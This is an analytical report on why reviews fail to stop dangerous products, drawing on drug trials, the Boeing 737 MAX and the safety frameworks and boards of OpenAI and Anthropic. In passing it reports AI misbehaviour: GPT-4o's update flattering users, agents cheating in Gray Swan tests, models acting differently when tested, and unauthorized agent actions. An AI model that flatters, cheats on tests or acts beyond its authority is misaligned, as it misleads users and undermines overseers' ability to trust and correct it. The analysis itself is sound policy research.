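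*New product success factors* compared 123 successful projects, 80 failures and 47 projects that managers had stopped. If reviews worked well, the stopped projects should have resembled the failures, but they generally didn't on measures such as product advantage and market attractiveness. They also didn't differ from the successes in the way the failures did. A computer simulation of managers' evaluations showed that errors of judgment could produce this pattern. These results give some reason to doubt that managers stopped the right projects, though they don't prove that managers stopped good ones.

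*Get fat fast* examines whether stage-gate reviews lead companies to drop projects that could have succeeded, when people usually underestimate the workload at the start. This could happen if a team plans ten months for a job that needs fifteen, because a sound project would then look late at every gate.

Wrongly stopping sound projects also affects safety, because it raises the share of a company's releases that are dangerous. In the earlier example, the review approves 2 of 20 dangerous projects and 40 of 80 sound ones, so 4.8% of approved projects are dangerous. If managers worried about missed deadlines approve only 20 of the sound projects, that share rises to 9.1%, even though the number of dangerous projects approved stays the same. The relative pass rate doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

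A team that finds an unexpected fault in an AI model and takes three months to fix it will also look late. Managers who punish the delay could stop a project because its team was careful. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

### From failing products to dangerous ones

Whether managers heed a review matters for safety only when the review has found a problem. OpenAI's review largely missed the problem with its flattering update because no launch test measured sycophancy.

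When a review does find danger, escalation weakens it. Suppose managers would approve a fraction p of some group of projects if they always followed the review, but they override a fraction e of its decisions to stop. They then approve

p + e × (1 − p)

In the earlier hypothetical of 100 projects, 20 of them dangerous, managers approve half of the sound projects if they never override a review. If they override half of the reviews that tell them to stop, a rate close to the 52% who kept the valve, they approve three-quarters.

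| Kind of fault | Dangerous projects approved, without and with overrides | Relative pass rate, without and with overrides | Dangerous share of approved projects, without and with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic, and customers notice it | 2, then 11 | 0.2, then 0.73 | 4.8%, then 15.5% |
| Invisible | 10, then 15 | 1, then 1 | 20%, then 20% |
| Pleasing to users | 16, then 18 | 1.6, then 1.2 | 28.6%, then 23.1% |

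Escalation lets more dangerous projects through in every row, but it moves the dangerous share of releases toward 20%, the share without any review. It therefore does the most damage to reviews that would otherwise work well. It also weakens the effect of a review that favors dangerous products, though the total number of dangerous releases still rises.

This calculation assumes that managers override the review equally often for dangerous and sound projects, which may not be true. In Schmidt's experiment, participants at the last gate before launch continued the innovative product about one and a half times as often as the line extension. If dangerous AI systems are more often the novel ones, managers will override the review more often for them. For example, a new kind of agent that can spend money and run commands might well be both exciting and dangerous. But the flattering version of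 GPT-4o was only an update, so novelty is not a reliable sign of danger.

Large AI models also give managers a sound commercial reason to carry on. Suppose a company has spent $500 million training a model, needs another $20 million to launch it and now expects only $200 million in revenue. The project as a whole will lose $320 million, but launching is still $180 million better than abandoning the model. Launching it is therefore not the mistake that the experiments measured. In the valve experiment, the company could sell its machinery for more than the product would earn. An unreleased model may have some value for internal work, but probably much less than it would earn from customers. Anyone who wants to stop the release for safety reasons has to show that the danger outweighs the $180 million.

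The tendency to give less weight to whatever has gone badly seems especially relevant to AI. People who learned that the valve had a poor market share decided that market share mattered less. Managers whose model fails a safety test can likewise decide that the test is unrealistic. Sometimes they will be right, since Hsu and Arnesen found that models can behave worse in tests than in real use. An outsider would struggle to tell fair criticism of a test from an excuse, particularly if the criticism begins only after the model fails.

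AI developers can also reasonably hope to fix a fault in the next version, and that hope can keep them committed to a failing project. Nickel and colleagues cite experiments with 351 people in which those who believed that abilities can grow were more likely to persist with a failing project, expected less regret and thought success more likely. A belief in improvement is more plausible for software than for a valve whose production problem can't be corrected, but it could still lead managers to release a faulty model because they expect to repair it later.

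Managers may respond more firmly to danger than to poor sales, because a dangerous product can hurt people, and managers may face lawsuits and public anger as well as a lost investment. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, much faster than the experiments on failing products would suggest. But the company had an earlier version of GPT-4o ready to restore, so it could withdraw the update without giving up the product. The decision would have been harder if it had meant closing ChatGPT.

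The experiments also differ from many AI reviews because participants usually had to choose between continuing and stopping altogether. Managers at an AI company can instead delay a release, add monitoring or offer the model to fewer customers. Someone who would refuse to cancel a model might readily accept two more weeks of testing, so the share of participants who kept the valve (52%) is a poor estimate of how many managers would ignore a safety warning. The experiments are more comparable to an AI review when the fault has no known fix and the only safe choice is to give up the model.

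## What happens in industries where an outside regulator can also say no?

A drug company or an aircraft maker needs a government agency's approval before selling a new product. That gives even managers who care only about profit a reason to stop a dangerous project, which may never be approved. Drug companies seem to respond to this incentive early in development. But Boeing won approval for an airliner with a fatal fault, so the incentive depends on what the regulator can see.

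### Why companies drop drugs

In the United States, a company tests a new drug on people in three phases and decides after each one whether to pay for the next. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) describes the phases and cites average costs, in 2000 dollars, from a sample of 68 drugs at large companies.

| Phase | Typical number of people | What it tests | Average cost |
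|---|---|---|---|
| I | Fewer than 30 | Mainly safety | $15.2 million |
| II | Up to a few hundred | Safety and effect | $23.5 million |
| III | Up to several thousand | Safety and effect on a large scale | $86.3 million |

After Phase III, the company can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. Few drugs get that far. Garzón-Vico (2019) cites research in which 85% of biotech projects that entered Phase I failed before reaching the market.

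Drugs that fail in Phase II or III most often fail because they don't work. Harrison (2016), in *Phase II and phase III failures*, attributes about half of the failures in those phases between 2013 and 2015 to lack of effect. Shih (2018) reports a similar share, roughly 50 to 60%, in a series of studies covering 2008 to 2015. The remaining failures are due to toxicity, business decisions and other causes.

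These figures understate how often companies drop drugs for safety reasons, since laboratory and animal tests remove many toxic compounds before anyone takes them, though some still get through. Waring, Arrowsmith and colleagues (2015), in *An analysis of the attrition of drug candidates from four major pharmaceutical companies*, pooled the records of AstraZeneca and three other firms and concluded that safety failures needed more work. They also concluded that further control of compounds' physical and chemical properties was unlikely to change the overall failure rate much.

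Commercial criteria also matter before the first trial. *A Breath of Fresh Air*, an analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects from 1980 to 1994, notes that companies choose which compounds to test based partly on expected profit and on whether a new drug would take sales from one they already sell. The reason a company records for stopping a project can therefore be somewhat arbitrary. If a company drops a drug because it causes nausea and a rival's doesn't, managers could reasonably record the reason as either safety or the market.

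### How a likely refusal becomes a cost

Guedj and Scharfstein use a simple rule for when a company should pay for a Phase II trial:

p × X − I ≥ A

Here p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is the value of further development if it does, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get for the compound if it stopped now.

Suppose a drug trial costs $24 million and has a 30% chance of success, success would be worth $200 million, and the company could sell the compound today for $5 million. Continuing is worth 0.3 × 200 − 24, or $36 million, which is more than the sale would bring, so the company should go ahead. Now suppose that staff find signs of slow liver damage. Patients wouldn't notice it for years and would take the drug in the meantime, so without a regulator the project might still look worth $36 million. But if the FDA would probably refuse the drug, the value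 of a successful trial might fall to $60 million. Continuing would then be worth 0.3 × 60 − 24, or −$6 million, so managers would stop even if they had never considered the harm to patients.

A commercial review thus now catches a fault that customers can't see, and the FDA doesn't have to refuse anything for this to happen. Chemists who expect a refusal may drop a compound before any gate review, so the number of applications the agency turns down is a poor guide to its influence.

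Required trials stop sound drugs too. Guedj and Scharfstein cite an estimate of $802 million for getting one drug approved, including the cost of failed attempts. A safe drug for a rare disease might be worth only $70 million if its trial succeeded. With the same 30% chance of success, the company would lose $3 million on average if the rules required a $24 million trial, but gain $11 million if a $10 million trial were enough. Approval rules therefore lower the relative pass rate only if they discourage dangerous projects more than sound ones. That seems likely for drugs, because the trials test for the harm itself.

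### Companies with only one drug

Guedj and Scharfstein wanted to know whether companies with little else to sell push weak drugs too far. Their explanation adds a term to the rule:

p × X − I + b ≥ A

The extra term, b, is what the managers personally gain by continuing the project, such as their jobs or the value of expertise that is useful only for this drug. It can also stand for excessive optimism. In the liver example, continuing loses $6 million and stopping brings in $5 million, so the managers will continue if b is more than $11 million. Senior managers at a company with twenty drugs have less reason to favor any one of them.

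To test this, they followed 235 cancer drugs that public companies put into Phase I trials between 1990 and 2002. They called a company "early stage" if its yearly revenue was $30 million or less. These companies generally had nothing on the market and only one or two drugs in trials. They then split the early-stage companies into those with at least $30 million in cash and those with less.

| Type of company | Drugs in Phase I | Moved to Phase II within two years | Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | Share of all its drugs to reach Phase III this way |
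|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45.3%) | 22 (34.9%) | 15.8% |
| Early stage, less cash | 55 | 28 (50.9%) | 7 (25.0%) | 12.7% |
| Early stage, more cash | 41 | 31 (75.6%) | 1 (3.2%) | 2.4% |

The early-stage companies with plenty of cash moved three-quarters of their drugs, 31 in all, into Phase II, but only one of those into Phase III. Tumors shrank in about 4% of their Phase II patients, compared with 12% at mature companies. Early-stage companies with less cash behaved more like mature ones, probably because they had to persuade outside investors to pay for the next trial.

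The data don't support the idea that small companies take more risks because they are trying for bigger successes. Early-stage companies' drugs were about as novel as those of mature companies, and the seven they launched earned less, averaging $108 million in their third year against $204 million for mature companies' drugs. The possibility that large companies have better drugs is harder to rule out. *A Breath of Fresh Air* found established companies more innovative than newer ones, even after allowing for how each chose its projects. Better drugs would explain mature companies' stronger Phase II results, but not why early-stage companies would move more of their drugs forward if those drugs were weaker.

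Phase I trials mainly test safety, but neither side effects nor tumor shrinkage in Phase I had a statistically significant effect on whether a company went on to Phase II. The estimates are imprecise, and cancer patients accept side effects that would rule out a drug for a milder illness. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that companies act on the safety data they collect in Phase I.

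OpenAI and Anthropic each depend mainly on one family of models, while Google could delay a Gemini model and still earn money from advertising. By the same logic, OpenAI and Anthropic should find it harder to abandon a model, especially when they have recently raised a lot of money. A large partner might not restrain them. Nearly two-thirds of the early-stage companies' drugs had a partner, usually a big drug company, and those drugs were about as likely to move to Phase II as the companies' other drugs.

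The little evidence on AI doesn't fit this prediction well. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest agents cheated least, and one of Google's cheated most. The prediction could still be right, because the tests measured how models behave, not how willing managers were to stop one. But a company with one product also has more to lose from a scandal over it, which Guedj and Scharfstein's model leaves out.

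When a small company pushed a poor drug into Phase II, the trial usually exposed it, and shareholders bore most of the financial loss. But if an AI developer pushes a dangerous model past its release review, the model may not be tested again until the public uses it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia 13 minutes after takeoff. In March 2019, another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after takeoff. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, had certified the plane in March 2017.

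The Boeing 737 MAX was an excellent project by commercial criteria. It burned less fuel than its predecessor and had become Boeing's best-selling jet before the first crash, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It was the twelfth variation on a design from 1967, so a stage-gate process would have counted it as a line extension. Boeing also designed it so that pilots of the previous 737 could switch without simulator training, which saved airlines money.

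The plane's larger engines made it less stable in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors measuring the angle at which the plane met the air. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings. On the Lion Air flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

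The same aircraft had malfunctioned the day before. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out the problem and told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain didn't record that step, so the next crew never learned of it.

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blame both Boeing and the FAA. They describe faulty assumptions about how pilots would react, pressure to keep up production, and a lack of openness by Boeing's managers. Boeing had decided against a warning light for MCAS and did not tell pilots about the system. Drawing attention to MCAS might have led the FAA to require more training, which would have weakened one of the plane's selling points.

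A regulator can therefore give a company a reason to hide a fault as well as a reason to fix it. Which of these managers choose depends on how likely they think the regulator is to find out. In this case, the FAA had handed much of the checking to Boeing. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* summarizes the committee's finding that Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and that the agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee took that as proof that the rules were inadequate, since two planes of a compliant model had crashed in less than five months.

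### What directors have to oversee

Boeing's shareholders sued its directors on the company's behalf in Delaware, whose law governs the company. Under that law, directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them of the company's most serious risks, and must then pay attention to it. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Shareholders rarely win such claims, but Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight in Wake of Boeing Crashes* describes an earlier case in which the court treated food safety as "mission critical" for a food company and found that the board had failed to monitor it. Courts later applied the same principle to a drug company that had broken FDA rules.

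In September 2021, the judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, refused to dismiss the case against Boeing's directors but dismissed the claims against the company's officers. According to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, she found that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability on all but one of the claims. The shareholders had alleged that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, didn't discuss safety regularly, and had no procedure requiring managers to report on it. The reviews that directors held focused on whether the factories would meet their production and revenue targets. Zurn also let the shareholders pursue the claim that directors had ignored the warning from the first crash.

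If those allegations were right, Boeing's board ran a commercial review without a safety criterion, and it couldn't have reacted to MCAS because nobody was required to tell it about the system. The allegations never went to trial. In a settlement that the court approved in 2022, Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to change its board. The company created a safety committee, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair.

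A second accident tested those changes in January 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and never put them back. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026) dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

This time the board discussed safety at every meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Directors heard about inexperienced workers, defective parts from a supplier, and debris left inside aircraft. They also heard that employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps and, in 2023, that efforts to correct this had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn called these reports yellow flags rather than red ones. She concluded that managers were working on the problems, and that none of the reports showed the board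 a violation so clear that failing to act would have been bad faith.

The law requires directors to try, and they can meet that duty while the danger remains. After the accident, federal investigators described the production errors as symptoms of "systemic nonconformance issues", and the FAA alleged 97 instances of noncompliance after an audit. The reforms probably made the board better informed, but workers still didn't put four bolts back. The FAA applied stronger pressure. It grounded 171 planes, capped MAX production at 38 a month and said it would keep the cap until it was satisfied with Boeing's corrections. Managers who cared only about output then had to care about quality too.

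Delaware courts are much stricter about a board's oversight of legal compliance than about its oversight of business risk, where directors have wide discretion. Zurn also applied this distinction to Boeing's production targets, which the shareholders called unsafe but didn't claim were illegal. The distinction could matter a great deal for AI. Aircraft makers work under detailed safety rules, so a dangerous fault is often also a legal violation, but few laws limit how often an AI agent may cheat or how much a chatbot may flatter. Directors who accept those risks have probably made a business decision, which a court would be reluctant to question.

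The duty is also owed to the company and its shareholders, so the money from the 2021 settlement went to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to seek compensation elsewhere.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Drug trials have endpoints that researchers agree on in advance, such as tumor shrinkage or death. In 2006, Pfizer stopped torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug it had high hopes for, after more patients died in the group taking it than in the comparison group. Guedj and Scharfstein point out that even trial results are often open to interpretation. But AI developers have no agreed measure of deception or unauthorized action, and the system they are testing may recognize the test and behave better because of it.

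Drug companies also expose people to a new product gradually. Fewer than 30 patients take it first, then hundreds, then thousands, and each group is larger because the previous one gave some reason for confidence. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users went from a limited trial to hundreds of millions of people within two days. AI companies can release models in steps, but usually no outside agency decides when they may take the next one.

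The biggest difference is that regulated industries need legal approval in advance. If an agency could refuse an AI model, safety faults would cost the developer money before release instead of only afterward. The agency would have to know what to test for, and the 737 MAX case suggests that it could end up relying on the developer's own staff, who understand the system best. It would also have to decide which changes need a new approval, because AI developers may alter a model every few weeks, whereas a drug company sells the same compound it tested. Boeing's use of a 50-year-old design for the MAX shows how much a product can change while keeping an old name.

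Harm from AI is also often harder to trace than harm from aircraft. Investigators established that the bolts were missing even though Boeing had no record of removing them, and recorded flight data linked both MAX crashes to the same software. An AI agent that deletes a database can leave similarly clear evidence in its logs, but a hospital hit by a cyberattack may never learn which model helped write the malicious program. When someone has a breakdown after months of conversation with a chatbot, nobody can observe how that person would have fared without it. Drug trials address this problem by using a comparison group. Companies could do something similar by following users of two versions of a chatbot for long enough to count serious harm as well as clicks.

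## Who can stop a release at an AI company?

No American agency has to approve an AI model before a company sells it, so the power to stop a release lies mostly within the company. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit parent can halt a release that management wants. Anthropic once promised to pause if its safeguards fell short, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. At both companies, the people who can stop a release can still face commercial pressure.

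### What OpenAI's safety framework covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main safety framework, and the version of April 15, 2025 appears to be the latest it has published. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a capability if staff can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm that would be impossible with the tools available in 2021 and would be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

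Each capability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by giving someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, such as the ability to break into many well-protected systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

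Many kinds of dangerous behavior fall outside these rules. The April 2025 version of the framework dropped persuasion because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. Nine days later, OpenAI began rolling out the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The older rules on persuasion probably wouldn't have stopped that update either, but the timing shows that the framework had little to do with the decision. The framework applies to a minor update only if the model's capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly, so the commercial review was the main check on sycophancy. Deception matters under the framework mainly when a model is already at the High or Critical level, so a less capable model that lies to its users can pass.

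In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators in California and Europe. It sets a much lower bar for serious harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, and also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. That may be right for organized propaganda, which is easier to see in use, but this approach also means that manipulation is unlikely to delay a launch.

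The framework has also fallen behind the models. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when the company already suspected that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with stronger safeguards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote on September 28 that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. Those practices may well be stricter than the old rules, but outsiders can't hold OpenAI to them while the framework is unfinished.

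### Who decides at OpenAI

Before a release that the framework covers, staff run automated tests and send a report on the model's capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, it also reviews a report on the safeguards, which covers the ways severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend the release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It aims for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

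OpenAI's advisory group can't stop a release. The chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue, makes the final decision and determines how much remaining risk to accept, or chooses someone else to do so. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and chair, generally for a year at a time, and can make a decision without consulting the group.

The group's advice can still influence that decision. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations. A chief executive who overrules the group leaves a written record that directors, employees or a court might later read. In the experiments on failing products, by contrast, an executive could ignore a stopping rule and nobody outside the room was likely to find out.

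The quality of the advice depends on the staff who prepare the reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. If the company did move that work into other teams, the people who assess a model could end up reporting to the people who want to launch it.

OpenAI's board can reverse management's decision. Under the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information from management. The committee has also had a more specific power since October 2025.

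### What OpenAI promised Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024, it proposed a restructuring that would have ended that control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, pressed it to change the plan. OpenAI instead left the nonprofit in charge of appointing the business's directors and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which has to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

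Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization in return for several commitments, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can require further safeguards. It can also halt a release, even if the model meets every threshold OpenAI has set.

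This last power could cover dangers that the framework leaves out. If the committee had learned in April 2025 that an update flattered people who had delusions, it could have stopped the launch under these rules without showing that thousands might die. But the committee might not have learned of the problem, because OpenAI's testers disagreed about how serious it was, and the Delaware commitments don't require managers to tell the committee about every complaint regarding a model's tone.

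The ban on considering stockholders' interests removes an argument that would be legitimate at most companies. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost OpenAI $500 million in sales and halve the chance of a serious accident. An ordinary board could weigh the lost sales against the lower risk. OpenAI's directors cannot count the lost sales as a harm to stockholders, but they can still consider what the public would lose by waiting, such as a month of better medical advice. They could also argue that the mission depends on revenue to keep the company at the forefront. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes an arrangement in which the mission and commercial success "advance together". A director who wants to approve a launch can therefore usually find a reason that fits the mission.

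The commitments also change who can complain. Boeing's shareholders had to sue its directors, and the settlement money went to the company. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. Senior executives must be available to meet with the attorneys general's offices at least once a quarter. An attorney general would probably act only after something had gone wrong, because quarterly meetings are too infrequent to follow a product that changes every few weeks.

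### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the restructuring took effect, seven of the eight members of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Every other member of that committee, which could stop the company's releases, was therefore also a company director. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance.

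Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan, considers the outcome a substantial improvement but worries about the directors who serve on both boards. They have to consider stockholders when they discuss ordinary business and ignore them when they discuss safety. The campaign doubts that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could do this consistently. The two subjects are also hard to separate, since finishing a safety test often means missing a launch date. The attorneys general require these directors to attend yearly training on their duties, which might help them notice such a conflict but does not remove it.

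The campaign has three further objections:

- Other stockholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, although they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. They could use this power against directors who seemed too cautious.
- The agreements don't fully define the committee's powers. A document from September 2024 apparently describes them, but OpenAI has not made it public.
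- The nonprofit owned 26% of the company when the restructuring took effect, a stake worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to favor speed.

The objection about the nonprofit's stake is weaker than it looks, because a disaster could destroy much of the stake's value. But like any company, the nonprofit can't lose more than it owns, so it has less reason to worry than the public does about a catastrophe that would cost the public trillions. The secrecy about the committee's powers seems more serious, because an attorney general or a journalist would struggle to invoke powers they can't read about.

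OpenAI had promised to have, within a year, a second nonprofit director who did not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano as a director. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Christiano also advises the US government center that evaluates AI models, but he will recuse himself there from model evaluations and anything concerning OpenAI.

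His appointment gives the committee another member who knows how such models work and has no duty to the company's stockholders. It fulfills OpenAI's promise but doesn't remove any of the seven original directors from the company's board.

The advantage of overlapping boards is that the company's directors hear about its plans early. But Kolter, who is not one of those directors, receives everything they regularly receive and can attend all their meetings. If that works for Kolter and Christiano, it would presumably work for the rest of the committee. The committee could then still hear about plans early, and fewer of its members would have divided loyalties.

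### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, explains that the original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards required at each one, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. If the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and release. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

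In a commercial review, the safeguards would be a condition for passing, no matter how much customers wanted the model.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally (Anthropic, 2026). It argued mainly that one developer's pause would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on, and could let them set the pace. It also pointed out that governments had been slow to act and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

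The new policy separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it plans to do itself. It also requires a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some with outside review. Anthropic said these changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8.

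Anthropic's argument has some force. A company that stops alone loses revenue, researchers and influence over its rivals, and customers can buy a similar model elsewhere. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop. This is the race that Askell and colleagues described. A pause can also do good even if no other developer joins it. Giving up revenue would be evidence that a developer believes its own warnings, and legislators might take that more seriously than another report.

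The promise may also have been weaker than it looked, because Anthropic wrote its own rule and could rewrite it. In experiments by Boulding and colleagues, executives who set their own stopping rule were hardly more willing to stop, while a rule set by someone else worked better. Still, under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a public change before it could go ahead without the safeguards, and outsiders noticed the change.

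Anthropic's newest models had some of the lowest rates of cheating in Gray Swan's tests, and dropping the promise doesn't show that its models have become more dangerous. But a company can build relatively well-behaved models and still have weak rules for stopping a dangerous one.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the stock market

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees are supposed to choose directors who will balance the public's interests against the stockholders'.

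The Trust now also helps review safety. GovAI reports that the 2026 policy requires the board and the Trust to approve a risk report in some circumstances. A later change lets the Trust request an outside review of these reports, according to a version history from Anthropic (2026).

These powers are weaker and less direct than those of OpenAI's committee, which can halt a particular model. Anthropic's trustees, if they objected to a release, would mainly have to rely on the directors they had elected, who could overrule or replace the chief executive. That might take weeks, while a company can release a model in a day. But the trustees are more independent than OpenAI's committee because they don't sit on the company's board, so they don't have the divided loyalties that worry critics of OpenAI.

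In late 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A public listing doesn't by itself end the Trust's right to elect directors. But when Anthropic created the Trust, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Early investors knew about the Trust when they invested, but the sale will bring in new stockholders, many of whom will mainly want a return.

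A stock market listing could make Anthropic more or less willing to release a dangerous model. A listed company has to report results every quarter, and delaying a model might lower its share price within hours. It also has to disclose serious risks to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. An executive who knows that a model has a dangerous fault would therefore have a new legal reason not to call it safe. This reason is strongest for faults that could cost Anthropic a lot of money and weakest for harm to outsiders that nobody could trace to the company.

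### When a rival releases first

Rules about competitors can bring commercial pressure into a safety framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

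The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard does little good if the danger already exists elsewhere. Whether that is true depends on the danger. Suppose a rival's poorly protected model creates a 2% yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack. If attackers always choose the model that is easiest to misuse, OpenAI could lower its safeguards almost to the rival's level and the chance would stay close to 2%.

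Now suppose the danger is that an agent takes a disastrous unauthorized action. The rival's agents do not replace OpenAI's, so each company adds its own risk. If each has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.02)² = 3.96%

The clause is therefore easier to defend when the risk is that a model helps attackers than when the risk is that it acts without authorization. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out the second case, but nobody can measure such small probabilities precisely, and the managers who estimate them will be losing customers to a competitor.

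The requirement to stay ahead of the rival limits how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's block 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% but not to 40%. Two companies that both followed this rule could not get into a race to undercut each other, but both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

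Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. It may therefore accept a model that would have seemed alarming if no similar models existed.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar provision. If a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its requirements, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved the subject to an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Under the version adopted in February, Anthropic would delay if it judged both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

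The rule calls for caution when Anthropic is ahead, which is when a delay would harm it least. But in a close race, every company can reasonably believe that it isn't clearly leading, and then no one has to wait. Whether the safety rule applies therefore depends partly on a commercial judgment about market position.

### How twelve frameworks compare

Other large developers also had safety frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind's required a corporate governance body to decide, before release, whether the case for a model's safety was adequate. Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. xAI, now SpaceXAI, unusually set a numerical limit on dishonesty. The company could release a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases on the MASK honesty benchmark. A definite limit is easier to check than a promise to use good judgment,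 but this one would allow the release of a model that lied in 49% of those cases.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave each company a percentage score on every criterion, with quotations and reasons. They also weighted the criteria by importance, so a company's overall score is

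w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆₅s₆₅

where each s is the score on one criterion and each w is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A criterion with a weight of 2% on which a company scores 25% adds half a percentage point.

The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so a company at the median could triple its score by adopting practices that other companies already use.

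| Part of the framework | Best practice combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 47% | 16% |
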